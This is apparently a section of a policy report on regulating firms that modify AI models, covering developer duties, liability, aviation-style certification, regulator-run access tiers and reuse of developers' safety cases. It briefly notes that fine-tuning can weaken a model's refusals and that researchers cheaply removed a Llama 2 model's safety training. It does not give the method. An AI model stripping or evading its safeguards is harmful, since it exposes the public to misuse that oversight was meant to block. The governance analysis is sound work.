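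Regulating upstream developers would place the work on a few firms with more money and expertise than most downstream firms. A government could require these developers to test likely modifications, leave a safety margin for modifications they haven't tested, check the identities of customers who fine-tune models, and explain which changes are unsafe. One developer's work would protect all its customers. These requirements would mainly provide the assessment of what a model can do and some of the safeguards.

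However, many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, and the regulator would still have no power over the modifier. A developer might also ban all modifications or keep customers' conversations for longer. Williams and colleagues describe another loophole, in which a company barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

The lightest option is to rely on guidance and liability law. Governments can issue guidance without new legislation and try out duties before making them compulsory. Liability law can cover harms that no regulator predicted, and it imposes costs only when harm occurs. A modifier may also be well placed to foresee the harm because it knows its field. This option doesn't directly provide any of the four parts, but it gives firms a reason to obtain them.

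Liability works badly for catastrophes. Victims might struggle to prove which company was careless, and a small company could not pay for the damage. A firm with $2 million in assets that caused $1 billion in losses could cover only 0.2% of them, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to prevent the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance now and include downstream modification in any rules they write for upstream developers. They recommend that governments then monitor harm from modified models and regulate modifiers directly if the other measures leave too much risk.

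### Which modifiers would have duties

For that last step, Williams and colleagues sketch a test to identify the modifiers that might need regulation. The first question is whether the original model is already regulated. If it is, the modifier has duties if it intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or has other reasons to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks relevant to dangerous work, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the added risk.

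This test suits the laboratory better than a compute threshold alone would, because a warning about laboratory data or a higher score on a protocol test could bring the laboratory within the rules. But it works poorly in two other cases.

Cursor's Composer 2 might fall outside the test because its base model, Kimi K2.5, is probably below the EU's compute threshold. Under a law using that threshold, Cursor would then have no duties as a modifier, even though its own training took the model well past the threshold. Williams and colleagues recognize that a less advanced model could become dangerous after enough improvement, but they start with regulated models to keep the number of affected firms small. A government could cover such cases by also applying the test when the modified model itself crosses the threshold.

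The other problem is that the word "knowingly" would give firms a reason not to test their models. A bank that tests its fine-tuned model and finds more harmful answers knows that the model's refusals have weakened, and may have to register if it keeps using the model, whereas a bank that never tests may not know. Requiring everyone who modifies a regulated model to run an inexpensive test before and after the change would remove this incentive.

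### Modifying an aircraft

Williams and colleagues compare these duties with aviation. In the US and EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by adding winglets to save fuel, must get a supplemental type certificate. It must test how the change affects the whole aircraft, since a part that is safe on its own could still make the aircraft unsafe.

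Aviation regulators treat changes to an aircraft differently according to their effects. Minor changes have no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance, structural strength or reliability. Major changes need more scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. An AI regulator could similarly exempt a bank that adjusts a chatbot's tone, require a limited assessment from the contract laboratory, and treat Composer 2 as a new model.

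The comparison supports testing the modified model as a whole, but AI governance lacks an equivalent of the certified design that an aircraft modifier starts from. Cursor started from a model with no public finding on severe misuse. The effects of a modification are also harder to predict in AI. An engineer has good reason to expect that new seats won't weaken an aircraft's brakes, but fine-tuning a model on harmless conversations can weaken its refusals to help with crime. A regulator therefore couldn't safely classify a change as minor from its description alone, and would need at least some test results.

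### Access tiers run by regulators

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose controlling who may use a system according to what it can do. Developers' frameworks specify what the developer must do as capabilities rise, but focus less on who may use those capabilities. Under the proposal, independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would set the tiers and oversee access.

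| Tier | Intended use | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning about AI | Broad, and possibly anonymous | Can be open |
| 2 | Research, development and business use | Registration and monitoring that increase with capability | Open or restricted |
| 3 | Frontier systems and work with serious consequences | Vetted organizations, with full logging and the power to revoke access | Not publicly available |

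Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating determines the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Tests for dangerous capabilities should be the main factor in deciding whether a model belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3, and regulators could reuse developers' existing thresholds to set the boundary. A customer's harmless purpose can't lower the tier that the model's capabilities require, so a frontier model would be in Tier 3 for both a game studio and a power company.

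The highest-rating rule can produce odd results because Toh and Jain would place any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3. If a firm downloaded a small Tier 1 model, gave it a scaffold and let it sort invoices overnight, the system would be in Tier 3, where weights should not be public, even though anyone could already download the model. The scheme needs to separate limits on the model from limits on the agent, because a small model with broad permissions may need close supervision even when restricting access to its weights would achieve very little.

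Toh and Jain also argue that a safety evaluation of an open-weight model does not transfer to modified versions. Their evidence mainly concerns safeguards. In one study, for example, researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. This evidence is much less relevant to capability findings, and OpenAI's worst-case finding for gpt-oss probably transfers to most modified versions.

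The main change under the proposal would be that a regulator could revoke access even if the developer wanted to keep the customer. The proposal would also make identity checks and logging consistent across developers. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers are already similar, but OpenAI sets the rules and can change them. A public system would need new institutions, reliable tests and cooperation between countries. Toh and Jain acknowledge that it would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, and that some weights would still leak or come from developers elsewhere.

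### Building on the developer's safety case

None of these proposals gives a small firm a detailed threat model, though the developer has one and could share part of it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a firm that modifies a model might meet a safety duty by showing that its version stays within the limits of the original developer's safety case, rather than by writing a complete case of its own.

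For this to work, the developer would have to state those limits in terms a customer can check. It might specify how much data a customer can use for fine-tuning and on what subjects, which tools and how many attempts its tests covered, and which safeguards must remain in place. A firm within the limits would keep its records and run a few inexpensive tests, while a firm outside them would need a new assessment.

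Microsoft already intends to pass on some of this information. Its framework provides for documentation that summarizes the evaluation results, the deeper capability assessment and the safeguards. The documentation could also list tasks that would be essential for a High or Critical rating and that the model robustly fails. If a customer's training or tools enabled the model to do one of those tasks, the customer would know that the old rating might no longer apply.

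This would give downstream firms the two parts they find hardest to produce, the capability finding and the threat model. It would not give them staff to monitor the product or authority over its users. The developer would have to do more testing, and if it feared blame for its customers' mistakes, it might set the limits so narrowly that almost every useful change fell outside them.

Sharing the limits could also help attackers. If OpenAI warned against training gpt-oss on records of failed experiments, the contract laboratory would know exactly when to seek a new test, but an attacker would also learn what data to collect. OpenAI's study had already revealed the model's weakness at troubleshooting, so the warning would probably add little danger. The developer of a closed model could give such details only to vetted customers and require them to keep the details confidential. The developer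 of an open-weight model doesn't know who all its users are, so it can warn them all only by publishing the limits, which attackers could also read.
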